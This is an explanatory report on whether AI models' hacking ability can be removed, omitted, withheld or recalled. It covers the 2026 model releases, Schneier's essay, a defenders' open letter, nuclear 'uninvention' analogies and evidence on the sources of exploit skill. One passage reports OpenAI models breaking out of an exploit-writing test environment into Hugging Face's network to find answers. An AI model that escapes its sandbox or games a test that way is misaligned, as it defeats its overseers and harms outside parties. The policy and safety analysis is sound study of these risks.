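# Can dangerous security knowledge be withdrawn from AI models trained on the public internet?

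## Background: security knowledge, trained models and four ways to withdraw a capability

Large language models learn from text and computer code, most of it copied from the public internet. That material contains a great deal about computer security, including descriptions of software flaws, accounts of how an attacker could use them, and the tools for doing so. By 2026 the strongest models could find new flaws on their own and write working attacks on them. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026, it noted that two years earlier the best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks.

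Governments and AI companies have since tried to keep the ability away from attackers. Many security specialists say it is too late, because the knowledge is public and any competitor can train on it. Whether they are right depends on what "knowledge" and "withdrawing" mean, and both sides use the words loosely.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is the working code, or the series of steps, that turns the flaw into an attack. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, Just Security's analysis of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview and its consequences. Writing exploits took skilled people a lot of time, which is why Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name the model's ability to write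 exploits, more than its ability to find flaws, as what worried Anthropic most.

### What security researchers publish, and why

Researchers' shortest publications are vulnerability reports, which list the product, the affected versions and the severity of the flaw. A write-up also explains how the researcher found the flaw, why the software misbehaves and often how an exploit for it works. Researchers also release tools and give talks at conferences such as DEF CON, and recordings of the talks are posted online. They customarily tell the software's maker first and wait, often for 90 days, so that a repair (a patch) exists before they publish the details.

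The public record comes from programmers as well as security researchers. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, keep a public history of every change, including the patches and the programmers' notes on what they were fixing.

Hackers were sharing security knowledge before the web existed. Patrick Fussell, who heads the IBM team that plays the attacker in security exercises, sketches this history in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. Early hackers traded homemade magazines and bulletin-board files. Mailing lists came next, and then Metasploit, a toolkit that gave the field a common way of thinking about how to build and launch an exploit. The unspoken rule was that anyone who worked something out shared it with the community.

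People published for practical reasons as well as social ones. A company that can keep a flaw secret can also put off repairing it, and publication removes that option. Defenders cannot watch for an attack they have never heard of. Fussell describes how one person wrote the original post, another then built the tool, and a third worked out how to detect its use. Newcomers learned the trade by reading the results.

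Criminals and spies read them too. State hackers used Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from Windows computers, almost as soon as its author released it, and ransomware gangs have used frameworks that professionals wrote for authorized testing. People in the field have argued for years about whether to publish offensive tools. Critics say publication lowers the barrier for attackers. Supporters answer that they need the same tools, and that capable adversaries will work out the techniques anyway without telling anyone. Fussell takes a middle position and thinks sharing among professionals has usually been worth it.

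Because of AI, Fussell doubts that the balance will hold. After reading about a technique, a novice used to have to set up a laboratory, debug repeated failures and practise before being able to use it, and defenders could use that time. A model that has learned the technique from the write-up can do much of that work for the novice. This is a practitioner's judgment, and he offers no measurements. Still, he identifies what is new about the present dispute, which is the shorter delay between reading and doing rather than any change in the publications.

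### How published material enters a model

To train a model, a developer first collects text using programs called crawlers, which copy billions of web pages. The developer adds public code, removes duplicates and junk, and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The collected text already includes blog posts, code repositories and recorded talks about security, so nobody needs to search for them.

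Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which amounts to a guessing exercise repeated trillions of times. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really did come next, and computes an error:

L = −ln *p*

If the model gave the right token a 1 percent chance, L is about 4.6. If it gave a 50 percent chance, L is about 0.7. For each number inside the model, the program calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made L smaller, then adjusts the number very slightly in that direction. These numbers, called weights, make up the whole trained model, so anyone who has them can run it and alter it.

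Nobody can delete a fact from a model the way one deletes a file, because a model has no index of where each fact is stored. In training, one sentence about a flaw in a program shifts an enormous number of weights by minute amounts, and millions of unrelated sentences shift the same weights. Each fact therefore depends on many weights that also support other facts. Some parts of a network matter more than others for a given fact, so people trying to remove it can target those parts, but changing them also affects other knowledge. Removal is harder still when a fact is repeated in the training data. A well-known flaw appears in the original report, news coverage, patch notes and forum threads in several languages, and a model that has lost what it learned from one of these sources may still produce the fact from what it learned from another.

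Pretraining mostly teaches a model to continue text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make it good at completing tasks, such as repairing code until it passes its tests. The model attempts the tasks, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This stage needs tasks that a program can check, but no new text. The Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-weight base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company credits all of the improvement, in both security work and programming, to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments. If the company's own account is correct, the model became markedly better at security work without further training on web text.

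The last ingredient is the harness, software separate from the weights that gives a model tools, divides up its work and checks its results. Models usually run inside one. The Israeli firm A Security, for instance, uses models to run a system of four cooperating agents that try to exploit web applications. A better harness can get better results from the same weights, so what people can do with a model may keep growing after training ends.

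### Knowing a fact and having a skill

Imagine a parking machine whose programmers forgot about leap years. On February 29 it cannot work out when a ticket should expire, so it prints one that never does. The mistake in the program is the vulnerability, and buying a ticket on that day is the exploit. A model that has read about this machine can tell a driver what to do. What it has is a fact: it is short, it concerns a single product, and it loses its value once the owners install the patch. (That can take a while. Just Security points to a lag of weeks to months between the release of a patch and its installation, which is why old facts stay dangerous.)

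The leap-year story doesn't help a model that is given the program of a different parking machine, one that handles leap years correctly and that nobody has written about. The model has to read the code and work out what its programmers assumed, perhaps that clocks only run forward. It has to notice that clocks go back an hour one night each autumn, then work out when a driver would have to press the button to park for free. It has to test this and correct itself when the first attempt fails. This skill combines reading code closely, knowing about clocks and calendars, and testing guesses patiently, all of which a model also needs to write good parking software.

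A developer could easily remove the leap-year story from the training material without removing the skill. Removing the skill looks much harder, because so much of it is ordinary programming ability. Mythos Preview is consistent with this. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its security abilities grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. How far hacking can be separated from programming is still an empirical question, which the parking machine example cannot settle.

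Distinguishing recall from skill in a real model takes care, because a high score on well-known software can overstate the skill. The security firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find vulnerabilities in open-source code. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs the firm examined, the model was helped by code it had reconstructed from memory, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The model may have discovered the flaws in those runs, or it may have partly remembered the code.

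Models can also find flaws they have not memorised. A Security generated new web applications and planted flaws in them, so that no model could have seen them in training. GLM-5.3 found 86 percent of the planted flaws in a typical run and found every one at least once over three runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The conditions somewhat favoured the models, which worked inside A Security's own harness and started from a list of 100 leads rather than having to find their own. The planted flaws, though new, may also have been of familiar kinds.

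Flaws that no human had found before are better evidence, because there is no report of them for a model to recall. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber, its model built for security work, helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The model also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The Linux figures are OpenAI's own, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified all 81 Firefox flaws as high severity and has begun to release fixes.

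### Removal, omission, withholding and recall

People who talk about withdrawing a capability may have any of four different things in mind.

Removal means taking knowledge or skill out of a model that has already been trained. Unlearning methods attempt this by adjusting the weights until the model no longer gives the unwanted answers. Omission means training a new model so that it never acquires the knowledge or skill, for instance by filtering the pretraining text. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the offensive abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Either removal or omission could produce such a reduction.

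Withholding leaves the skill in the model and limits who may use it, or for what. A developer can admit only vetted customers, or put a safety classifier in front of the model, which is a separate model that blocks requests and answers it classifies as dangerous. Recall means taking back a model that has already been released. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how Anthropic recalled a model in June 2026, within days of releasing it, after a US government order.

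Anthropic could do so because the model was hosted, meaning it ran only on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so they could cut off access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and keep a copy, so the developer loses control of them once they are public (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A downloader can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a small amount of data, which may restore what the developer removed.

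| | What it acts on | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The weights of a finished model | Possible, and users cannot reach the weights to reverse it; how much skill really goes is disputed | Only before release, and downloaders can try to train the skill back in |
| Omission | The training material and practice tasks of the next model | Possible, at the cost of a new training run | Possible before release, but downloaders can add the missing material |
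| Withholding | Access to a model that still has the skill | Works while the vetting and the classifiers hold | Only by not publishing the weights |
| Recall | A model already released | Works: the developer switches it off | Fails: the copies stay in circulation |

All four methods apply to only one developer's model. A rival may reach the same level independently, or faster through distillation, which means training its model on the stronger model's outputs. The capability lag is the time between the first model reaching a level of skill and the next developer's model, or the first open-weight model, reaching it. In the summer of 2026, AISI put the open-weight lag in security work at four to seven months.

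### 2026 in outline

- April 7: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it generally because of its hacking ability, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported. About 50 organizations got access through a program called Project Glasswing, to repair their software first.
- June: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Days later the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, and the company disabled the model for all customers.
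- June to September: Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16 and those of GLM-5.3 in August. On September 29 Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived."
- September 3: OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, which its post *Path to Astra* (2026) named as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Astra completed nine of ten simulated attack scenarios in Irregular's tests, against three of 13 for GLM-5.3 in a similar but not identical set, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.
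- Autumn: China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot AI released models with reduced offensive skill, and that Alibaba kept back the weights of its newest flagship.
- November: OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on November 5. On November 30 Anthropic put off its newest model by six weeks because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported.

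## The argument that the knowledge cannot be withdrawn, and the main replies

The case against trying to take hacking ability back from AI models usually arrives in pieces, in blog posts, interviews and open letters, and the people who make it tend to skip the steps they find obvious. Written out in full, it has five:

1. The material from which a model learns to attack software is public.
2. Training turns that material into a skill, and nobody can cut the skill out of the model afterwards.
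3. Other developers will reach the same level of skill, and some of them will publish their weights.
4. Restrictions on one company's or one country's models therefore burden defenders, who obey them, without stopping attackers, who can go elsewhere.
5. Governments and companies should therefore give up trying to withdraw the ability and put their effort into defence.

A reader can accept most of these steps and still reject the last one. The argument's best-known advocates rely far more on some steps than on others.

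### Schneier's essay

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at Harvard University and the University of Toronto, made the bluntest version of this argument in August 2026, in Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. The month before, OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could write exploits. The models broke out of the test environment and into the network of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they expected to find the answers. Schneier argues that plenty of other models could have done the same. He calls the available controls (access for selected users only, export controls on models and chips, blocked queries, compulsory kill switches, a pause in research) "all futile."

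His reasons are practical. Most controls apply only within one country, and most have no effect on a model that people run on their own machines. He estimates that any technical lead the American companies still have is a few months, and he thinks Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rivals their models in performance. He also puts great weight on the harness, the software around a model. He writes that the Czech firm Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness to reproduce Mythos Preview's results in finding vulnerabilities.

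The Aisle example is weaker evidence than it sounds. Schneier and his co-author David Lie had described Aisle's work more cautiously in April, when they wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security) that it replicated many of the anecdotes Anthropic had published. A flaw is easier to find once somebody has announced it, and whoever finds it still has to write the exploit.

Schneier does not argue in the August essay that developers are unable to remove the skill from a model's weights. His argument doesn't depend on that, because if anyone can download an equivalent model, it hardly matters whether Anthropic could remove the skill from its own. He does hold that attack and defence are the same ability, so a developer cannot give defenders the defensive skill alone.

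His example of the burden on defenders is Hugging Face itself. When the company wanted help analysing the attack, restrictions kept it from using OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, so it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. He expects the problem to grow, because newer models will attack software that older models wrote, and defenders will need the newest models to keep up.

Schneier concedes that there are no good answers and that any regulation would have to be global, which he thinks is close to impossible at present. His argument that controls are futile is therefore partly political, because his objection about national borders would no longer apply if governments agreed on worldwide rules. He asks the US government only for a clear promise not to ban models with strong security skills.

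The essay is hard to reconcile with what he wrote earlier in the year. In April he and Lie called it sensible to give the largest software makers early access, so that they could patch before adversaries caught up. In June, in Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026), he wrote that a ban could at best delay the problem briefly, and that the delay might be useful if people spent it working out what to do. In August he included limiting a model to selected users in his list of futile measures. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in between, which may have changed his mind. Or by "futile" he may mean only that no control will keep the ability from attackers permanently. If so, the three essays agree, and the August claim is much weaker than its wording suggests.

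An observation in the June essay also weakens the argument of the August one. Schneier wrote that experienced developers had been able to get creative and persistent behaviour out of AI systems since 2025, and that Claude Fable 5 made it available to everyone by requiring less expertise and less elaborate software from the user. If so, restricting Fable mostly removes ease of use, which matters most to the least skilled users. The restriction could therefore hold back an amateur even if it failed completely against an intelligence service.

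### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organized the other prominent statement of the argument. He and his co-signatories addressed it to the Secretary of Commerce and the National Cyber Director and published it on June 14, 2026, two days after the US government order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and its more powerful relative, Mythos 5. SC Media counted 126 signatures, including those of the chief executive of the security firm Sophos and the head of security at Zoom. Two days later there were nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

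The signatories describe the Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". The government had acted on a reported weakness in Fable's safeguards, but the signatories say this weakness allowed only code review, which GPT-5.5, Anthropic's other models and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7 could all do as well. They also say Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones, and they suspect that the Chinese government has better models in private. They therefore conclude that the order hurts defenders more than attackers, according to the summary in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

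They claim less than Schneier does. They mention Fable's "aggressive" protections, ask for rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and accept restrictions to the extent that public safety requires them. One of them, Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, gave a sensible test in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, a June 2026 WIRED article. He would ask whether each restriction meaningfully reduces the risk or mainly slows down people who are trying to make systems safer, and some restrictions might pass that test.

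Some security professionals criticized the letter. SC Media reports that Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the government's order, accused some signatories of playing down Mythos's offensive abilities after they had presented the model as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, said the letter contradicts itself. He added that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, since Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing.

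Two of the letter's claims are in tension. If equally good models are freely available, defenders who lose Fable can switch and lose little. They lose a lot only if Fable is better than the alternatives, in which case attackers lose something too. Hugging Face's experience in July fits both claims, since the restrictions shut the company out of the American models and it used a Chinese one instead.

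The signatories could answer the dilemma by arguing that the two groups are not equally free to switch. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, made roughly this point when he told SC Media that policy binds only defenders. A bank's lawyers may forbid its staff to paste source code into a Chinese service, while a ransomware gang faces no such restriction. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how particular organizations behave, so it would need evidence of what they did when they lost access.

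### Un-inventing a weapon

The idea that nobody can take back an invention is much older than these models. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

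Bostrom argues that censorship is at best a stopgap. To show why, he imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard wants to keep this secret, but he cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Suppose he convinces the government, which closes the physics departments. The dismissed physicists then have plenty of time to guess at the reason, and some of them guess right. Employees leak the secret, spies report it to their own countries, and scientists abroad make the discovery for themselves. Even if everyone forgot it, physicists would find it again once they resumed their research.

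Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, and Bostrom counts only nine states that have them. He partly credits treaties, but he also thinks humanity was lucky that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. People can know how a weapon works and still lack something they need to build it.

The missing ingredient can also be people. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) draw on the history of the weapons laboratories and the memories of bomb designers. They argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people carry in their heads and hands and cannot capture in equations or diagrams. In an article for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos,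 because designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

If nuclear weapons designers stopped designing and trained no successors, the physics would stay in the libraries but the skill would die with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the world would then have uninvented nuclear weapons in an "important (though qualified) sense", and that a country that wanted them again would have to reinvent a good deal rather than copy it. Ritchie (2023) takes the idea further in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. He argues that irreversible disarmament means unmaking a whole system of materials, competencies and institutions, and that the erosion of tacit knowledge is only one part of that.

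Which of these pictures fits an AI model? Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the definition of explicit knowledge that Spinardi and MacKenzie use, which is knowledge that people can formulate in words or symbols and can "therefore" store and copy by impersonal means, in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge has no such formulation, so it cannot effectively be passed on without people.

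The hacking skill in a model's weights fits only half of that definition. Nobody can read it out of the weights as a set of instructions, and in that respect it resembles a bomb designer's know-how. But the weights are a computer file, so anyone who has the file can copy the whole skill in an afternoon, with no apprenticeship.

AI models are a bigger change than the phrase "it's all public anyway" suggests. The write-ups were already public, but novices also needed practice to gain the tacit knowledge, which slowed them down, according to IBM's Patrick Fussell. When weapons designers at Los Alamos retire, their tacit knowledge can be lost. An open-weight model with strong hacking skill stores something like that knowledge in a file, so the slow forgetting that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe cannot happen once the weights are published.

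Uninvention is more plausible for hosted models, because a handful of companies hold the weights and could lock them up or delete them. A rival would then have to train its own model, which takes tacit knowledge of how to manage an enormous training run. But that knowledge would be lost only if the engineers who have it stopped this work for a generation, and at present the industry is doing the opposite. A rival might also rediscover hacking skill by accident. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, so a company that only wants a model that programs well may end up with one that can hack.

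Bostrom is the better guide to whether the ability could vanish from the world, but the nuclear history is more encouraging about whether it could stay scarce for a while. Scarce ingredients kept the bomb rare even after the idea was out. Running the largest AI models takes expensive hardware, which Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, calls "functionally supercomputers" in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, a CyberScoop report (Johnson, 2026). He was answering the fear that a model could copy itself across the internet, and his point is a strong reply to that fear. But unlike plutonium, these machines can be rented by the hour, so their expense is a weaker barrier to criminals.

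### Buying time, choosing otherwise, and managing the risk

Anthropic itself expects competitors to catch up. Logan Graham, who leads the frontier red team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told WIRED in April that the world had to prepare for these capabilities to be "broadly available in 6, 12, 24 months." The later WIRED article, *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, cites him to support the view that such models are inevitable. Graham would presumably agree, but he concludes that defenders should use the months before everyone else has the tools, and Project Glasswing was Anthropic's attempt to let them. His earliest date was about right. Less than six months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that comparable models had arrived.

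Bostrom agrees with Graham here, despite his line about un-inventing. He argues that even if every possible technology is bound to come, protective technologies should come before the destructive ones they protect against. If that is impossible, the shorter the gap, the better. He adds that a dangerous technology may be hard to use at first, so that only specialists can misuse it for some years, which gives others a chance to prepare. He thinks it can help "to buy a little time" even when the bad outcome is certain to become possible, but that time alone is not enough where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon.

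Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects the claim that the capability is inevitable. Writing in the Financial Times, he treats it as something developers chose to build and could choose not to. Recent events partly support him. Z.ai says reinforcement learning made GLM-5.3 better at security work, and if so, the company could have trained the model on other tasks. Schneier had used Moonshot's Kimi K3 to argue that control was hopeless, but Ding and Anderson say Moonshot is one of the companies that have since reduced their models' offensive skill.

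Mythos Preview is a difficult case for Milanov. If its hacking skill was a by-product of general training, avoiding that skill might mean building a model that is worse at programming, which few companies would do voluntarily. His position also depends on nearly every capable developer making the same choice, because one company that publishes a strong model's weights undoes the restraint of all the others.

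The experts Johnson quoted in September 2026 dispute how much is at stake. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne takes the summer's incidents seriously but objects to the leap from "AI can hack" to "AI will control everything". He would rather companies and open-source maintainers hardened their systems. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists familiar measures such as monitoring what AI agents do, limiting their permissions and detecting odd behaviour, and admits that these will reduce capability and speed somewhat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a network of hijacked computers capable of taking over the whole internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not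 explained how the attack would work, how the network would survive or how it would escape the police.

Most of this concerns AI agents that escape their developers' control. Hartman's measures work for a company that wants to restrain its agents. A criminal who has downloaded a model's weights won't limit its permissions, so only hardening the target's systems helps against him. These experts therefore give good reason to doubt that disaster is certain, but much weaker reason to think that ordinary controls can contain deliberate misuse.

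### Where the steps do not follow

Even if nobody can remove the skill from a model's weights, the developer of a hosted model can still withhold it, as long as the model's controls hold and nobody steals the weights. Similarly, a locksmith cannot unlearn how to open locks but can refuse to open one for a stranger. The claim that the skill cannot be removed matters far more for open-weight models, whose developers cannot withhold anything after release.

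The fact that a model's training material is public also doesn't prove that its abilities are. Every hacker in the world could read the web pages Mythos Preview learned from, but almost none of them could do what it does. When Anthropic restricted the model, it withheld the product of an expensive training run.

Another reply is that a delay can be worthwhile even if others will eventually match the restricted model. Security researchers act on this view when they withhold the details of a flaw for the customary 90 days, knowing that the secret will come out. Schneier and Lie made the same comparison in April on Schneier on Security, describing the restricted release of Mythos Preview as in many respects the responsible disclosure that researchers had long urged. The analogy is imperfect because a disclosure deadline covers one flaw and one maker, while a restricted model may find thousands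 of flaws in software whose maintainers have no time to repair them. How much defenders can do with a delay has to be settled by counting the flaws they patch.

Government policy can also affect whether competitors release similar models. Tarah Wheeler, chief security officer of the consulting firm TPO Group, told WIRED that other companies probably had similar capabilities and were holding them back while they watched how the government treated Anthropic. She meant this as evidence that such models were coming regardless. She offered no proof, but if she is right, the order against Anthropic made several other companies more cautious, which suggests that such orders are not futile.

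Finally, strengthening defence does not require abandoning restrictions, since a government can pay for patching and limit access at the same time. The two conflict only where a restriction excludes people who would have done the patching. Schneier's view that attack and defence are inseparable complicates his own position, because it implies that every general release meant for defenders also equips attackers. Whether defenders still benefit more than attackers depends on how fast each side can use what it gets.

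Each step, then, depends on a question of fact:

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The source material is public | How much of the skill comes from public security writing, and how much from programming ability and practice tasks that the developer chose? |
| Nobody can cut the skill out | How much skill survives the best removal methods, how cheaply does fine-tuning restore it, and does the model still program well? |
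| Others will reach the same level | How long is the capability lag, for hosted and for open-weight models, and for writing exploits as well as finding flaws? |
| Restrictions burden defenders without stopping attackers | Who actually loses access, and what do they use instead? |
| Policy should turn to defence | How many more flaws do defenders repair with a delay than without one, and how many would the excluded defenders have repaired? |

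## Where a model's hacking skill comes from

Outsiders have to infer where a model's hacking skill comes from by testing the finished model and reading what its developer discloses, because they cannot watch it learn. There are three likely sources, and a strong model probably draws on all of them.

One source is recall of published security research. If most of the skill came from this, withdrawing it would be fairly easy, because a developer could leave the write-ups out of the next model's training text and lose little else. Another source is general ability at reading code, reasoning and finishing long tasks. If most of the skill came from that, a developer could withdraw it only by selling a model that is worse at programming, and any rival's good programming model would have the skill too, whether or not the rival wanted it to. The last source is deliberate training, which a developer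 can choose not to do. In this training, the developer gives the model security tasks during reinforcement learning and rewards successful attacks.

Deliberate training is therefore the most hopeful explanation for people who want companies to show restraint. A company that wants to protect its lead has less reason to welcome it, because a rival can train its own model on similar tasks.

### How much recall can explain

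Recall helps models hack, as GLM-5.3's use of remembered code in Irregular's tests showed. Preventing such recall would mean excluding both security write-ups and popular open-source projects from the training text, but models learn to program from those projects.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues tried to rule out memory as an explanation in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) by having the model look for zero-days, or previously unknown flaws. They gave it a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, along with a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability, and left it to read and experiment. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that human reviewers and automated testing tools had missed. The setup was simple, so most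 of the skill must have come from the model.

Mythos Preview's training data cannot have included the zero-days it found, but it may have included many similar flaws. Security researchers have catalogued common programming mistakes, and a model trained without that catalogue might have missed these zero-days. Finding them shows that Mythos Preview does more than repeat its training data, but not how much it relies on published methods.

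A test by Cheng and colleagues on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency, has the same limit. They used 12 exploits that became public after every tested model's training text ended. Mythos Preview reproduced all 12 thefts in simulation. It can't have memorised them, but it may well have read about similar ones.

One exploit is better evidence that the model can also go beyond published methods. It comes from ExploitBench, a test by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley in which models write exploits for 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The public exploits for one of these flaws worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had once privately discussed the approach the model used, but quickly dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and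 colleagues quote Lee as saying that the model carried it out "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique."

This is a single case, from the handful of attempts that Lee and Brumley studied closely. The flaw was public, and the model could draw on everything else people have written about attacking V8. Lee also does not know what was in the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the developer's report on the model's tests, lists private datasets and text generated by other models as training data, alongside public web pages. Even so, two specialists had considered this route and given up on it, and a model that could only repeat what others had published would probably have done the same.

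Filtering security write-ups out of the pretraining text might therefore make a model slower or less knowledgeable, but the model would probably keep some of this skill.

### By-product or training target

Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking skill came with its general ability. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not "explicitly train" the model for it, and that the same improvements made the model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

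This is plausible because cheating the parking machine required the same reading, guessing and testing that developers train models to do on ordinary software projects.

Some retellings went further than Anthropic did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* says Mythos developed its abilities independently, without any direction from the company's engineers. But the engineers chose the training data, set the programming tasks and decided what to reward. Anthropic's word "explicitly" also allows for tasks that teach security as a side effect, such as repairing a program that crashes.

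The rival explanation is that Anthropic trained its model to hack. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, a blog post published four days after the model's announcement, Beren (2026) suggests that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. Beren, who works on training models, calls the idea highly speculative and claims no inside information.

Beren argues that hacking suits this kind of training because it is far easier to check whether an attack succeeded than to invent one, and open-source software provides an enormous supply of targets. Anthropic already had the isolated test machines it used to train programming models. It had also been measuring its models' hacking ability for safety reasons, and could have turned those tests into practice tasks. Mythos Preview improved enormously at security, substantially at programming and less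 at most other things, and Beren thinks such a spike usually comes from targeted practice.

The AI Now Institute's claim that developers chose to build this capability is true only if something like Beren's account is true. But Beren is guessing about something Anthropic knows. Anthropic also has a motive for its denial, since a company looks better if its model turned out to be dangerous than if it trained the model to be dangerous. Outsiders don't have the training records, so they have to judge between the two accounts on indirect evidence.

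The spike in scores is weaker evidence than Beren suggests, because general improvement can produce one too. Suppose an exploit takes *n* steps and the model gets each step right with probability *p*. If it can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing is

P = *p*ⁿ

On a 20-step task, a model that has a 90 percent chance of getting each step right finishes about 12 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it finishes about 67 percent of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden new skill when a task is long enough.

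The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up at a time when models were already improving rapidly at security work. By June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of security tests, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* from the research group Epoch AI. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own safety body, describes both as general-purpose models. Two companies would reach a similar level at a similar time if hacking skill comes with general ability, but also if both had started training on attacks, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

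Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 suggests that deliberate training works, whether or not Anthropic used it. But even on Beren's account, practice only works on a model that already programs well. A model that programs poorly would almost never complete an attack, so training would have almost nothing to reward.

Beren is pessimistic about secrecy because, if targeted practice produced the skill, the most dangerous leak is the news that such practice works, and anyone could guess that from Anthropic's announcement. Other companies and open-source developers could then build their own practice tasks without needing a model as large as Mythos Preview.

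### Opus 5, a model without deliberate security training

The closest thing to an experiment is Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the company did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill at them probably comes from general improvement. It compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, whose system card Anthropic had published eight weeks earlier, and with Mythos 5, which only vetted partners may use. Anthropic ran the tests with its safeguards off, so the scores measure what the models can do, including things ordinary customers could not get them to do.

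One test draws on OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for automatically testing open-source software. Anthropic chose about 830 starting points in 228 fully patched programs. It asked the model to find a flaw in each program, without hints about where to look, and then get as far as it could towards an exploit. A crash scores 0.2, and taking control of what the program does next scores 1.0, the maximum.

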